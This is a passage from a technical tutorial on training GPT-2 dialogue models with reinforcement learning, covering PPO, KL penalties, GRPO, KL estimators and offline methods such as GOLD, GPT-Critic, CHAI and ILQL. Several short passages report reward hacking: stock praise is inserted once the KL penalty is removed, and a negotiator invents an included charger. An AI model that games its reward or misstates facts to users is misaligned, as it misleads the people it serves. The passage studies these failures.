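| end of text | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The token rewards add up to 0.80, the score of 1.0 minus a net penalty of 0.20. "Soup" gets a small bonus because the policy now gives it a lower probability than the reference model does. Such bonuses can't outweigh the penalties on average, because the average log-ratio over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence, which is never negative.

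Ramamurthy and colleagues print the formula with the policy's log-probability subtracted from the reference model's, which, taken literally, would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model. Ziegler and colleagues give the correct order.

The last three columns show how the value head divides the credit. The predicted returns are invented for the example. The prediction error is the token's reward plus the change in the predicted return:

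$$\delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

After "Try the", the value head expected a return of 0.60, and after "soup" it expected only 0.40, so "soup" gets an error of $0.02+0.40-0.60=-0.18$. The advantage adds the errors of later tokens, each shrunk by another factor of $\lambda$:

$$A_t=\delta_t+\lambda\,\delta_{t+1}+\lambda^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

The table uses generalized advantage estimation with $\lambda=0.95$ and no discount. With $\lambda=0$, "soup" would have an advantage of -0.18 and become less probable, only because the value head's prediction fell after it. With $\lambda=1$, the predictions after the token cancel out, and the advantage is the return that followed minus the prediction before the token, or $0.90-0.60=0.30$. A high $\lambda$ therefore reduces the effect of value head errors on training, but makes the advantage depend more on chance in the individual sample.

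### What clipping does

Sampling is slow, so PPO makes several passes over each batch. After the first adjustment, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the replies. PPO keeps track of this with the ratio $\rho$ between a token's current probability and its probability when it was sampled. Each token contributes

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,0.8,\,1.2)\,A\big)$$

to the objective, where clip replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. At the start every ratio is 1, and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient. Suppose a later pass has brought the ratio of a token with an advantage of 0.5 to 1.35. Without clipping it would count as 0.675. With clipping it counts as $1.2\times0.5=0.60$, and raising its probability further would gain nothing.

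| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped | Clipped | Counts as | Remaining push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.675 | 0.60 | 0.60 | None |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 | Up |
| -0.5 | 1.35 | -0.675 | -0.60 | -0.675 | Down |
| -0.5 | 0.70 | -0.35 | -0.40 | -0.40 | None |

Because the objective takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, clipping removes a token's gradient only when the token's probability has already moved far in the direction its advantage favours. If updates for other tokens have moved that probability the wrong way, the gradient can still correct it.

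Clipping limits how much a token's probability can change in one round, but not over a whole run. A token whose probability grows by 20 percent in every round becomes about six times as probable after ten rounds. Only the KL penalty restrains the total drift, because it is always computed against the same frozen model.

### The published settings for dialogue

Ramamurthy and colleagues trained GPT-2 on DailyDialog to generate the next turn of a conversation from up to five previous turns. A quarter of the reward came from METEOR, a measure of word overlap with the human reply. The other three quarters came from a classifier that checked whether the reply had the same purpose as the human one, such as asking a question or giving information.

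| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.000001 |
| Tokens sampled per round | 1,280 |
| Tokens sampled in total | 128,000 |
| Passes over each batch | 5, in groups of 64 tokens |
| Clipping range | 0.2 either side of 1 |
| Initial KL coefficient | 0.2 |
| Target KL | 0.5 |
| $\lambda$ | 0.95 |
| Sampling | 20 most probable tokens, replies of up to 50 tokens |

The learning rate sets the size of each parameter change. Here it is a tenth of what the same team used for maximum likelihood training on film reviews. *trlX* (Havrilla, Zhuravinskyi and colleagues, 2023), which describes a library for training much larger models, also recommends a rate about ten times lower than for supervised training. This is probably because a bad update does more lasting harm in reward training. It makes the model sample worse replies, and the model then trains on them, whereas supervised training continues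 on the same recorded replies, which can correct the mistake.

Batch size matters too. Ziegler and colleagues used a learning rate roughly 14 times higher for their style tasks, but each of their batches held 1,024 texts, so the noise in individual texts largely averaged out. The DailyDialog batches hold only about 64 replies at 20 tokens each, while Havrilla and colleagues advise at least 128.

By the same calculation, the entire DailyDialog run used about 6,400 replies, compared with two million texts in Ziegler's runs. Training on this few samples can change how often GPT-2 writes the replies it already produces, but the samples are unlikely to include good replies that it rarely writes. Reward hacking also has little time to develop.

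### Keeping the KL divergence on target

A fixed $\beta$ gives unpredictable results. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. Their solution was to choose the distance and let a controller adjust $\beta$ after each batch:

$$e=\text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}-\text{target}}{\text{target}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right)\qquad\qquad\beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+Ke)$$

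Ziegler and colleagues set $K$ to 0.1, and Ramamurthy and colleagues usually set it to 0.2. Suppose $K$ is 0.2, the target is 0.5 and the measured KL is 0.8. The relative error is 0.6, which the controller clips to 0.2. $\beta$ then rises from 0.2 to $0.2\times1.04=0.208$. If the KL then fell to 0.45, $\beta$ would fall by 2 percent.

The controller changes $\beta$ slowly by design. At 4 percent per round, $\beta$ takes 18 rounds to double and about 59 to grow tenfold. The DailyDialog run lasted only 100 rounds, so a badly chosen starting value could spoil more than half of it.

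KL targets from different papers are not interchangeable, because Ramamurthy's formula measures KL per token and Ziegler's measures it over the whole text. A target of 0.5 per token allows a total of 10 over a 20-token reply. At that total, a typical reply is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model. This limit is loose compared with the targets of 0.02 to 0.1 per token that Ramamurthy's team used for film reviews.

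Besides preventing collapse onto a few replies, the penalty keeps the policy near texts that the reward model can score reliably, as Ziegler and colleagues point out. It also helped define their style tasks, because labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

### What happened without the penalty

Ramamurthy and colleagues tested these choices most thoroughly on film reviews. The smallest GPT-2 received the start of a review and continued it for 48 tokens, and the reward was a classifier's score for how positive the text was. The perplexity scores come from GPT-2, and the figures are averages over five runs.

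| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Maximum likelihood on positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO, target KL 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 |
| PPO, target KL 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

Removing the penalty tripled the gain in sentiment, but the model did so by inserting stock praise whatever the review was about. One continuation repeated "I highly recommend these movies!" between invented star ratings. The share of distinct two-word sequences fell from 28 to 20 percent.

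The rise in perplexity is weaker evidence of harm than it seems, because the KL penalty keeps the policy close to GPT-2 and perplexity then measures how probable the text is under GPT-2. Maximum likelihood training on real reviews raised perplexity too. Human ratings, given on a scale from 1 to 5, are a better check. Removing the penalty raised the positive sentiment rating from 3.58 to 4.36 and lowered coherence from 3.46 to 3.16. Human-written continuations scored 4.13 for coherence. The raters often disagreed, but the drop in coherence was statistically significant.

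The experiment did not test any settings between a target of 0.1 and no penalty. A looser target might have kept more of the gain in sentiment while avoiding the worst repetition.

### The discount

A separate test varied the discount factor:

| Discount factor | PPO sentiment | PPO perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 | 35.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.605 | 33.5 |
| 1 | 0.651 | 41.0 |

Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that discounting the reward token by token works better than treating the whole text as one action. This conflicts with the usual practice of setting the discount to 1 when the text gets a single score at the end.

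The KL penalty may explain part of the result. With a discount of 0.95, the final score counts for 9 percent of its value at the first of 48 tokens, but that token's own penalty counts in full. Discounting makes the penalty heavier relative to the score early in the text, so removing the discount has some of the same effect as weakening the penalty. Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 successfully with a discount of 1, on texts half as long and with much larger batches. The film-review result is a reason to test discounting on GPT-2, but it doesn't show that discounting is better in general.

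The paper gives its standard discount factor as 0.95 in the text but 0.99 in the lists of settings, including the one for DailyDialog. At 0.99, the first token of a 20-token reply receives 83 percent of the final score, more than twice as much as at 0.95.

### Blocking improbable tokens

Ramamurthy and colleagues blocked improbable tokens with a variant of PPO they called Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO). NLPO keeps an extra copy of the policy and refreshes it only every few rounds. Before the policy samples a token, NLPO blocks every token that nucleus sampling from the copy, with *p* = 0.9, would exclude.

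Suppose that after "Try the" the copy gives "soup" a probability of 0.5, "fish" 0.3 and "salad" 0.15, and spreads the last 0.05 over the rest of the vocabulary. The policy can then sample only from those three words. If it gives them the same probabilities as the copy does, they become 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16 after rescaling.

At a target KL of 0.1, NLPO reached a sentiment score of 0.611 and PPO reached 0.602, with the same perplexity. With better settings, NLPO scored 0.637 and PPO scored 0.605. NLPO's results depended on the mask. Allowing only tokens in the top 10 percent of the probability lowered its score to 0.579, and the score was about 0.60 when the copy of the model that sets the mask was refreshed every round or every 50 rounds.

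These gains are modest given that NLPO needs an extra copy of the model, and the first is well within the variation between runs. NLPO also didn't prevent reward hacking. Without the KL penalty, its sentiment score rose to 0.858 and its perplexity to 41.4, almost the same as for PPO. This is probably because the mask comes from a recent copy of the policy. Once the policy has learned to write "highly recommend" everywhere, the mask allows it too after the copy is refreshed.

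### Dropout and mismatched sampling

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, often helps supervised training. But Ramamurthy and colleagues found that any amount of it often made the loss diverge in reward training. Ziegler and colleagues also trained their policy without it.

This may be because PPO's ratio reflects dropout noise as well as changes from learning. With dropout, the same parameters can give a token a probability of 0.30 in one pass and 0.22 in the next. The ratio is then 0.73, which is outside the clipping range even though the policy hasn't changed.

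The method for choosing tokens also has to be the same in training and in use. If training samples from the 20 most probable tokens but users get replies from beam search, the policy was rewarded for a different kind of text from what it now produces. Ramamurthy and colleagues report high rewards in training but low scores in testing when the methods differed, especially in translation. They give no figures for this, and their listed settings for translation use sampling in training and beam search in testing. For DailyDialog, they used the same sampling method in both.

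Ziegler and colleagues wanted the less random text that comes from sampling at a temperature of 0.7, so they divided the original model's logits by 0.7 and used the result as the starting model. The policy, the reference model and the finished system could then all sample at a temperature of 1.

### Why training starts with maximum likelihood

Reward training learns from differences between replies. If every reply the model writes to a message earns nearly the same score, there is almost nothing to learn from, even if the score is terrible. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the gradient for a single message:

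$$\|\nabla V\|\le 6\,L\,c\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

Here $V$ is the expected reward, $L$ is the maximum length of the reply, and $c$ measures how strongly the network's logits respond to its parameters. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own replies, and as it approaches zero, so does the gradient. Razin and colleagues show that the same problem affects PPO.

Suppose one good reply has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001, while every other reply has a reward of 0. The standard deviation of the reward, $\sigma$, is then about 0.03, and the reward gradient on the good reply's logit is only 0.001. Maximum likelihood training on that reply gives the same logit a gradient of 0.999. In a simplified model, Razin and colleagues prove that training time with rewards grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma^2$, which is about 1,000 here. With maximum likelihood, it grows no faster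 than $\log(1/\sigma)$, which is about 3.5.

More sampling doesn't solve this. In one experiment, the team used classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could calculate the expected gradient exactly, without sampling. Reward training still failed to learn the affected examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training learned them quickly.

They then looked at the text tasks in Ramamurthy's benchmark. In three of the seven, the model's outputs for many inputs earned a low average reward with almost no spread. One of these tasks was answering questions about stories, where the pretrained model, T5, often continued the story instead of answering. With reward training alone, the model scored 0.116 on the test set, against 0.544 when supervised training came first. Higher learning rates, higher temperatures and a bonus for randomness did not raise the reward on the training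 examples.

The supervised start can be short. Using 1 percent of the labelled examples and 40 percent of the usual training steps, Razin and colleagues reached 96 percent of the reward that a full supervised start gave. This phase seems mainly to get the model to attempt the task at all, so that some attempts score better than others.

The three worst-affected tasks all used T5. GPT-2 had little trouble continuing film reviews, since it already does that. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that DailyDialog did not need initial supervised training either. The risk is greater when the reward depends on something GPT-2 rarely writes, such as a belief state in a fixed format. An engineer can check in advance by sampling ten replies to each of a few hundred messages and looking for messages where all ten replies score about equally badly.

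Starting from a supervised model also improves the reference model. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that when the original model was bad at a task, the KL penalty pulled the policy back towards nonsense, and in two tasks the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. Using the supervised model as the reference largely fixed this.

### Replacing the value head with a group of replies

PPO keeps up to four networks in memory: the policy, the reference model, the value head and the reward model. Havrilla and colleagues found that they could freeze about half of a model's layers without lowering the highest reward it reached on a sentiment task. The policy and the reference model can then share the frozen layers. Memory is seldom a problem for the smallest GPT-2, since each copy takes about half a gigabyte. The value head causes more trouble because its errors carry over into the advantage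 estimates.

REINFORCE-style methods use an average reward instead. In the leave-one-out version, the policy writes several replies to the same message, and each reply's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at DeepSeek introduced in 2024, also samples a group of replies. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, and gives every token in the reply the same advantage. GRPO then uses PPO's clipped objective.

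| Reward | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 1.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | -0.13 | -0.28 |
| 0.0 | -0.67 | -1.39 |

With either method, the model learns nothing from a message if all the replies get the same reward, but the methods differ when the rewards are close. With rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the best reply's leave-one-out advantage shrinks to 0.013, while its GRPO advantage is 1.41, slightly more than before.

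GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group suits mathematics, where a checker marks answers right or wrong and any difference in reward reflects a difference in correctness. Yao and colleagues show that for such rewards GRPO in effect maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, which is why it gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems. In chat, a difference of 0.01 from a learned reward model is probably noise, but GRPO would train on it as strongly as on a large difference.

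The standard GRPO formula also divides each reply's contribution by its length. A reply with an advantage of -1 contributes -0.1 per token if it has 10 tokens but only -0.02 if it has 50. Training therefore discourages each token of a long bad reply less than each token of a short one, which could encourage a chatbot to ramble.

Ramamurthy and colleagues did not test REINFORCE in 2022 because earlier work had found PPO strictly superior. Ahmadian and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2024, but with models more than 50 times the size of the smallest GPT-2. Larger models write better replies before this training begins, so they may need PPO's safeguards less. For GPT-2 dialogue, the leave-one-out method is a sensible first choice because it has fewer parts that can go wrong, but it needs several scored replies to every message.

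### Estimating the KL divergence

The exact KL divergence between two models involves every possible reply, so programs estimate it from the sampled tokens. If $d$ is a token's log-ratio, the common estimators are

$$K_1=d\qquad\qquad K_2=\tfrac12 d^2\qquad\qquad K_3=e^{-d}-1+d$$

For the four tokens of "Try the soup", K1, K2 and K3 give totals of 1.00, 0.27 and 0.23. Although K1 and K3 differ here, both have the correct average over many samples, while K2 generally does not. K3 became popular because it is never negative and usually varies less than K1.

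A program can subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as in the worked example, or add it to the loss and let the software differentiate it, as GRPO usually does. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) warns that several open-source projects make a mistake by using the second approach. A correct estimate can have an incorrect gradient, because changing the parameters also changes which replies the model samples, and differentiating the estimate ignores this. The clearest case is K1, whose gradient, $\nabla\log p_\theta$, averages zero over the model's own replies. Adding K1 to the loss therefore adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference model.

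Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested the combinations on mathematics problems, using leave-one-out training and models of 7 and 8 billion parameters:

| Estimator | Where it goes | Gradient | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Reward | Correct | Stable, highest scores |
| K1 | Loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Incorrect | Partial or complete collapse |
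| K3 | Loss | Incorrect | Stable, lower scores |

With a small penalty, putting K1 in the reward beat putting K3 in the loss by 6 percent on mathematics and 19 percent on science questions for one model, and by 16 and 4 percent for the other. Training with K3 in the loss probably stays stable because K3's gradient is that of the forward KL divergence for each token, so it still pulls the policy towards the reference model, though not in the intended way.

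*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that K2, when used in the loss, has the correct gradient for a single token even though its value is wrong. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) studies models that don't write strictly from left to right. It finds that training was stable only with K2, while K3 caused sudden jumps in the gradient. The exponential in K3 is a likely cause, since at a log-ratio of -5, K3 is 142 and K2 is 12.5.

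Yao and colleagues point out that a penalty in the loss misses a token's effect on later tokens. This is true even when the gradient for each token is correct. In the worked example, "Try" has a penalty of only 0.02, but the reply it begins has a total penalty of 0.20. A penalty in the reward includes this effect because each token's advantage depends on the rewards that follow.

With GRPO, however, putting the penalty in the reward changes the group's average and standard deviation and gives every token in a reply the same share of the penalty. Yao and colleagues therefore calculate the GRPO advantage from the rewards without the penalty, then subtract for each token $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onwards. In their main test, on a 30-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of mathematics problems solved within 16 attempts.

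The 2019 recipe for GPT-2 already put K1 in the reward, so its users don't need to change it. The gradient argument applies to models of any size, but it is exact only for fresh samples, and PPO reuses each batch. Shah and colleagues also got better results with smaller values of $\beta$, but their reward came from a program that checks mathematical answers. Such a program is much harder to cheat than a dialogue reward, so their result is no reason to weaken the penalty for a chatbot.

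## Training from recorded conversations

On-policy training needs a score for every reply the model samples. If a program supplies the score, scoring takes only computing time. If the score depends on how a user answers, people have to respond to thousands of replies, including the bad ones. Offline training instead uses a fixed set of recorded conversations, which many organisations already have. In *End-to-End Offline Goal-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning via Policy Gradient*, Zhou, Rokhlenko and colleagues (2017) point to the large collections of transcripts in which trained staff help customers.

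Training from logs is also safer than training on live users. An untrained policy may offend the people it talks to, and a policy that learns from live users can learn bad behavior from them. Microsoft withdrew a chatbot in 2016 after it turned abusive within 24 hours. With logs, engineers can filter the conversations first and test the new policy before any user talks to it. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019) cites the need for this testing and the cost of collecting data as reasons to learn from logs.

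A simulated user would also avoid the cost and the risk, but the policy may learn to exploit the simulator. Verma and colleagues warn that the policy's language can then become unintelligible.

### Values for replies nobody gave

Many offline methods learn a value $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect after choosing $a$ in state $s$. The classic method, Q-learning, moves each estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

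where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $s'$ is the next state. The maximum covers every possible next choice, including the many that never occur in the logs. The network has no data on those choices, so its estimates for them can be far too high, and the maximum picks out the highest.

Suppose every token in a vocabulary of 20,000 has a true value of 1, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.25. The highest estimate will be about 2. Training then passes this overestimate back to the previous choice, and so on towards the start of the conversation.

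In on-policy training, the model would try the overrated token, receive a reward of only 1 and correct its estimate. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020) point out in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* that overestimates are even useful in on-policy training, because they lead the model to explore. In offline training, the model can't try the token, so the overestimate goes uncorrected.

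### A test on real chats

Jaques and colleagues trained more than 40 chatbots by maximum likelihood on film dialogue and Reddit conversations, and put them online for people to talk to. The chatbots were recurrent networks, an older design than GPT-2's. After filtering, the recorded conversations contained 45,179 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply.

For the reward, the team computed about 30 signals, such as positive sentiment or laughter in the user's next message. They kept the ones that were higher for replies users had upvoted. Conversation length, a popular measure of engagement, was not one of them.

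Their method adds two safeguards to Q-learning. It penalizes KL divergence from a language model trained by maximum likelihood, which keeps the policy near replies that the logs are likely to contain. It also estimates each future value several times with different parts of the network switched off, and uses the lowest estimate.

Eighty people then talked to the trained chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on five qualities, including fluency and empathy:

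| Training | Overall quality | Diversity | Total of the five ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood only | 2.65 | 4.05 | 16.03 |
| Q-learning | 1.30 | 1.15 | 8.70 |
| Q-learning, lowest of several estimates | 1.53 | 1.60 | 9.38 |
| Lowest estimate, only tokens likely under the language model | 1.80 | 3.22 | 10.17 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 2.23 | 2.65 | 12.18 |
| A softer form of Q-learning with KL penalty | 1.98 | 2.30 | 11.30 |

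Because questions were rewarded, the chatbot trained with plain Q-learning learned to ask only questions, in sentences of the maximum length such as "where did you say to me?". Adding a KL penalty corrected much of this behavior, but every chatbot trained offline with rewards still scored below the one trained only by maximum likelihood.

The two chatbots with a KL penalty drew more laughter and positive sentiment from users than the baseline, so the training raised the reward as intended. People liked them less mainly because the chatbots repeated themselves. Jaques and colleagues suspect that with so few logs, the policy converged on the narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

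The researchers also trained chatbots on one signal at a time. The best of these, rewarded for avoiding repetition, totalled 15.48, and its difference from 16.03 could be due to chance. The chatbot trained on votes totalled 14.53 and the one trained on user sentiment 14.40, which is no real difference, although the paper recommends signals such as sentiment over the upvote button, which people seldom press.

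### Weighting the recorded replies

The simplest way to avoid false values is never to evaluate an unrecorded reply. An engineer scores each recorded reply, turns the score into a weight $w_i$, and trains as before:

$$L(\theta)=-\sum_i w_i\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

With every weight equal to 1, this is the maximum likelihood loss.

Suppose the logs contain three replies to "I need a cheap hotel", once each, with returns of 0, 1 and 2. The average is 1, so the advantages are -1, 0 and 1. A common choice of weight is $e^{A/\beta}$, where $A$ is the advantage and $\beta$ controls how strongly it counts. With $\beta=1$, the weights are 0.37, 1 and 2.72, which sum to 4.09. The last three columns give the probabilities that a fully trained model would reach under each kind of weight:

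| Recorded reply | Return | Equal weights | Weight = return | Weight = $e^{A}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry, I found nothing." | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.09 |
| "Which part of town?" | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| "The Lodge is cheap. Shall I book it?" | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Under maximum likelihood, the logit gradient is $q_i-p_i$, as before. Weighting only replaces the data frequency $q_i$ with the reply's share of the total weight. If the model initially gives each reply a probability of 0.33, equal weights give gradients of zero, while the exponential weights give about -0.24, -0.09 and 0.33.

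If the advantage itself were the weight, "Sorry, I found nothing" would have a weight of -1, and the loss could fall without limit as that reply's probability approached zero. Exponential weights avoid this problem because they are always positive. A-LoL, a 2023 method that treats the whole reply as one action, drops recorded replies with a negative advantage.

The exponential version's target is the frequency of each reply in the logs multiplied by $e^{A/\beta}$ and rescaled. This is the KL-penalised target with the logs in place of the reference model, but the training text comes from the logs instead of the policy.

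Real logs rarely contain the same conversation history several times, so a network has to estimate the average return from similar conversations. In *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them*, Feng, Yang and colleagues (2023) avoid this step because they found that an extra value network made training unstable. They train a reward model on whole booking conversations so that the turn rewards have a higher total in conversations that went better. They then weight each turn by its reward.

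The experiments used MultiWOZ 2.0. "Inform" is the share of conversations in which the system offered a suitable place, and "success" is the share in which it also gave everything the user asked for. The combined score adds BLEU to the average of these two.

| System | Use of the logs | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinTL | Maximum likelihood | 84.9 | 74.9 | 17.9 | 97.8 |
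| CASPI | Weights, reward learned from pairs of conversations | 91.4 | 82.8 | 17.7 | 104.8 |
| RewardNet | Weights, reward learned from groups of three | 92.8 | 84.3 | 17.7 | 106.3 |
| RewardNet with policy gradient | Weights, plus the model's own scored replies | 92.6 | 84.3 | 18.4 | 106.8 |

Weighting brought most of the gain, and scoring the model's own replies added half a point. With a fifth of the training conversations, a similar version scored 100.2, higher than MinTL scored with all of them. These results call for some caution because Feng and colleagues trained their reward model to predict the combined score, the same measure they then used to judge the system. In a small blind comparison, though, ten people also rated the system's replies above CASPI's.

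Zhou and colleagues' 2017 method uses weights to encode a goal. It rewards a reply for overlapping with the recorded one. When the method trains on the recorded replies themselves, the overlap is perfect, so every ordinary turn has the same weight. A turn that correctly queries a database earns a bonus for each correct detail, such as the price range, which gives it more weight. With neither the bonus nor a correction for how the logs were produced, the method's training on recorded replies would be maximum likelihood training.

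### GOLD and the model's own confidence

Pang and He (2020), in *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations*, add a factor that none of these weights has. Their method, GOLD, asks how the policy itself would score, although the text comes from people. The standard correction multiplies each term by the policy's probability and divides it by the probability under whatever produced the data. They treat the divisor as constant, which leaves

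$$\sum_t \pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)\,Q_t\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability for the recorded token and $Q_t$ is a return. In the best version, $Q_t$ is the sum of the probabilities that a model trained by maximum likelihood gives to the next few recorded tokens. If both factors were constant, the formula would be the maximum likelihood gradient.

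If their returns are equal, a recorded token to which the policy gives a probability of 0.8 gets four times the weight of one at 0.2. GOLD therefore trains the model mostly on tokens to which it already gives a high probability. On the task of writing questions about a passage, GOLD raised a pretrained model's BLEU score from 20.7 to 22.0. Perplexity on human text also rose, from 6.0 to 7.7, because the model is no longer trained to cover everything people write.

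This made the output less sensitive to the choice of decoding method. With an older network, changing from greedy decoding to sampling from the 20 most probable tokens cut the maximum likelihood model's BLEU from 14.1 to 10.1, but GOLD's only from 16.1 to 15.4.

Pang and He tested GOLD on generating questions, summaries and translations, tasks where most good outputs resemble one another. In open conversation, the tokens to which a model assigns the highest probability often belong to replies such as "Fine, thanks", so I expect GOLD to make a chatbot duller unless the reward counteracts this.

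### Fine-tuning on a critic's choice

Weighting can only choose among recorded replies. *GPT-Critic*, which Jang and colleagues published in 2022, rewrites the logs instead. It works on a booking system built from a small version of GPT-2:

1. Fine-tune GPT-2 on the recorded conversations.
2. Train a critic, an added output layer on the same network, to predict the return of each recorded reply.
3. At every point where the system spoke, sample five new replies and keep the one with the highest predicted return.
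4. Put these replies in place of the recorded ones, and fine-tune the original GPT-2 on the revised conversations by maximum likelihood.
5. Go back to step 2 with the revised conversations.

The critic learns by minimising

$$\big(r+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

where $a'$ is the next reply in the conversation. There is no maximum over unseen replies. A maximum appears only in step 3, over five candidates, and with the errors assumed earlier the winner would look about 0.3 too good instead of 1. GPT-2's own loss is ordinary maximum likelihood throughout, so the method differs from imitation only in the text it imitates.

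Feng and colleagues list the published results on MultiWOZ 2.0 beside those of UBAR, the GPT-2 system that Jang's team started from:

| System | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR, maximum likelihood | 87.5 | 74.4 | 17.6 | 98.6 |
| GPT-Critic | 90.1 | 76.6 | 17.8 | 101.1 |

The gain is small, but fluency did not get worse. The gain is also smaller than CASPI's gain over MinTL, but this is weak evidence against the method because the underlying models and rewards differ.

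The revised conversations can become incoherent because GPT-Critic changes the system's reply but keeps the user's recorded answer. Suppose the clerk offered two hotels and the user said, "The second one, please." If GPT-Critic replaces the offer with a question about price range, the user's answer no longer makes sense, and both the critic and GPT-2 train on the mismatched exchange.

### A GPT-2 booking system from 2024

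Prajapat and Toshniwal (2024), in *Improving Multi-Domain Task-Oriented Dialogue System with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also started from UBAR. They add a second term to the maximum likelihood loss, in which GPT-2 writes its own reply by greedy decoding and a program scores it for task success and BLEU. The method is offline in the sense that no user takes part, but the reward applies to new text rather than to the logs. On MultiWOZ 2.1:

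| Training | Inform | Success | BLEU | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBAR, maximum likelihood | 93.7 | 82.0 | 17.6 | 105.5 |
| With the reward term | 95.2 | 84.6 | 16.8 | 106.7 |

Success rose from 78.5 to 81.9 percent on conversations that covered several services, such as a hotel and a train, but stayed at 94.2 percent on single-service conversations.

The evidence is thin. The 84.6 comes from the best of seven settings, and the paper compares those settings on the test conversations themselves. The weakest setting reached 82.7, barely above UBAR. UBAR scores seven points higher here than in Feng's list, on a slightly different version of the data, so results from different papers on this benchmark are hard to compare.

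The reward formula also adds 1 to every score and subtracts no average:

$$R=\alpha\times\text{success}+(1-\alpha)\times\text{BLEU}+1$$

With $\alpha=0.8$, as in the results table, and scores between 0 and 1, the reward is at least 1 for a failed reply and at least 1.8 for a successful one. Training therefore makes failed replies more probable too, though less strongly than successful ones. Subtracting a baseline from the reward would be an easy improvement to try.

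### Steering the decoder with values

Two other GPT-2 methods leave the language model unchanged after maximum likelihood training and use learned values only to choose what to write. CHAI, a price negotiator by Verma and colleagues, chooses among whole replies. A separate network scores the 25 combinations of GPT-2's sentences and prices, and the system picks one at random, favouring those with high values, because always picking the highest had made the seller repetitive.

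CHAI trains the value network by Q-learning, but takes the maximum only over replies that GPT-2 proposed:

$$\big(r+\gamma\max_{i}Q(s',a_i)-Q(s,a)\big)^2$$

This keeps improbable strings out of the maximum. One version also adds a penalty that lowers the values of replies outside the logs. The team tested each seller in 200 negotiations against each of five simulated buyers. Revenue is the sale price as a share of the list price, counting a failed deal as zero:

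| Seller | Deals closed | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, maximum likelihood | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| CHAI | 81.9% | 0.65 |
| CHAI with penalty on unrecorded replies | 88.7% | 0.67 |
| Older system with hand-designed dialogue acts | 80.4% | 0.66 |

The values made a large difference to GPT-2, though the older system earned as much. Sixteen people also negotiated with three of the sellers and rated them on four qualities, for a maximum total of 20. CHAI scored 15.8, GPT-2 alone 12.8 and a version of the older system 11.3. CHAI and GPT-2 alone were similarly fluent, as expected since they share a language model, but GPT-2 alone made senseless offers. For example, when a buyer offered $3,000 to rent a flat, it countered with $2,200.

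The reward does not measure honesty. The advertisement for the $135 phone did not mention a charger, but CHAI generated a message telling the buyer that one was included.

Implicit Language Q-Learning, or ILQL, steers every token. Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*, built it from copies of the smallest GPT-2. One copy learns the logs by maximum likelihood. Another predicts $Q$, the value of a token, and $V$, the value of the text so far, using two losses:

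$$\big(r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\big)^2\qquad\qquad \big|\tau-\mathbb{1}[Q<V]\big|\,(Q-V)^2$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[Q<V]$ is 1 when $Q$ is below $V$ and 0 otherwise. At $\tau=0.5$, the second loss makes $V$ the average value of the recorded choices. At $\tau=0.9$, it penalises a $V$ that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high. For recorded choices worth 0, 1 and 2, $V$ would be 1.00 at $\tau=0.5$ and 1.73 at $\tau=0.9$. ILQL thus gets close to the best recorded value without using the values of unrecorded tokens. A small extra loss lowers the values of tokens that the logs don't contain.

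When the system writes, it adjusts the imitating copy's probabilities:

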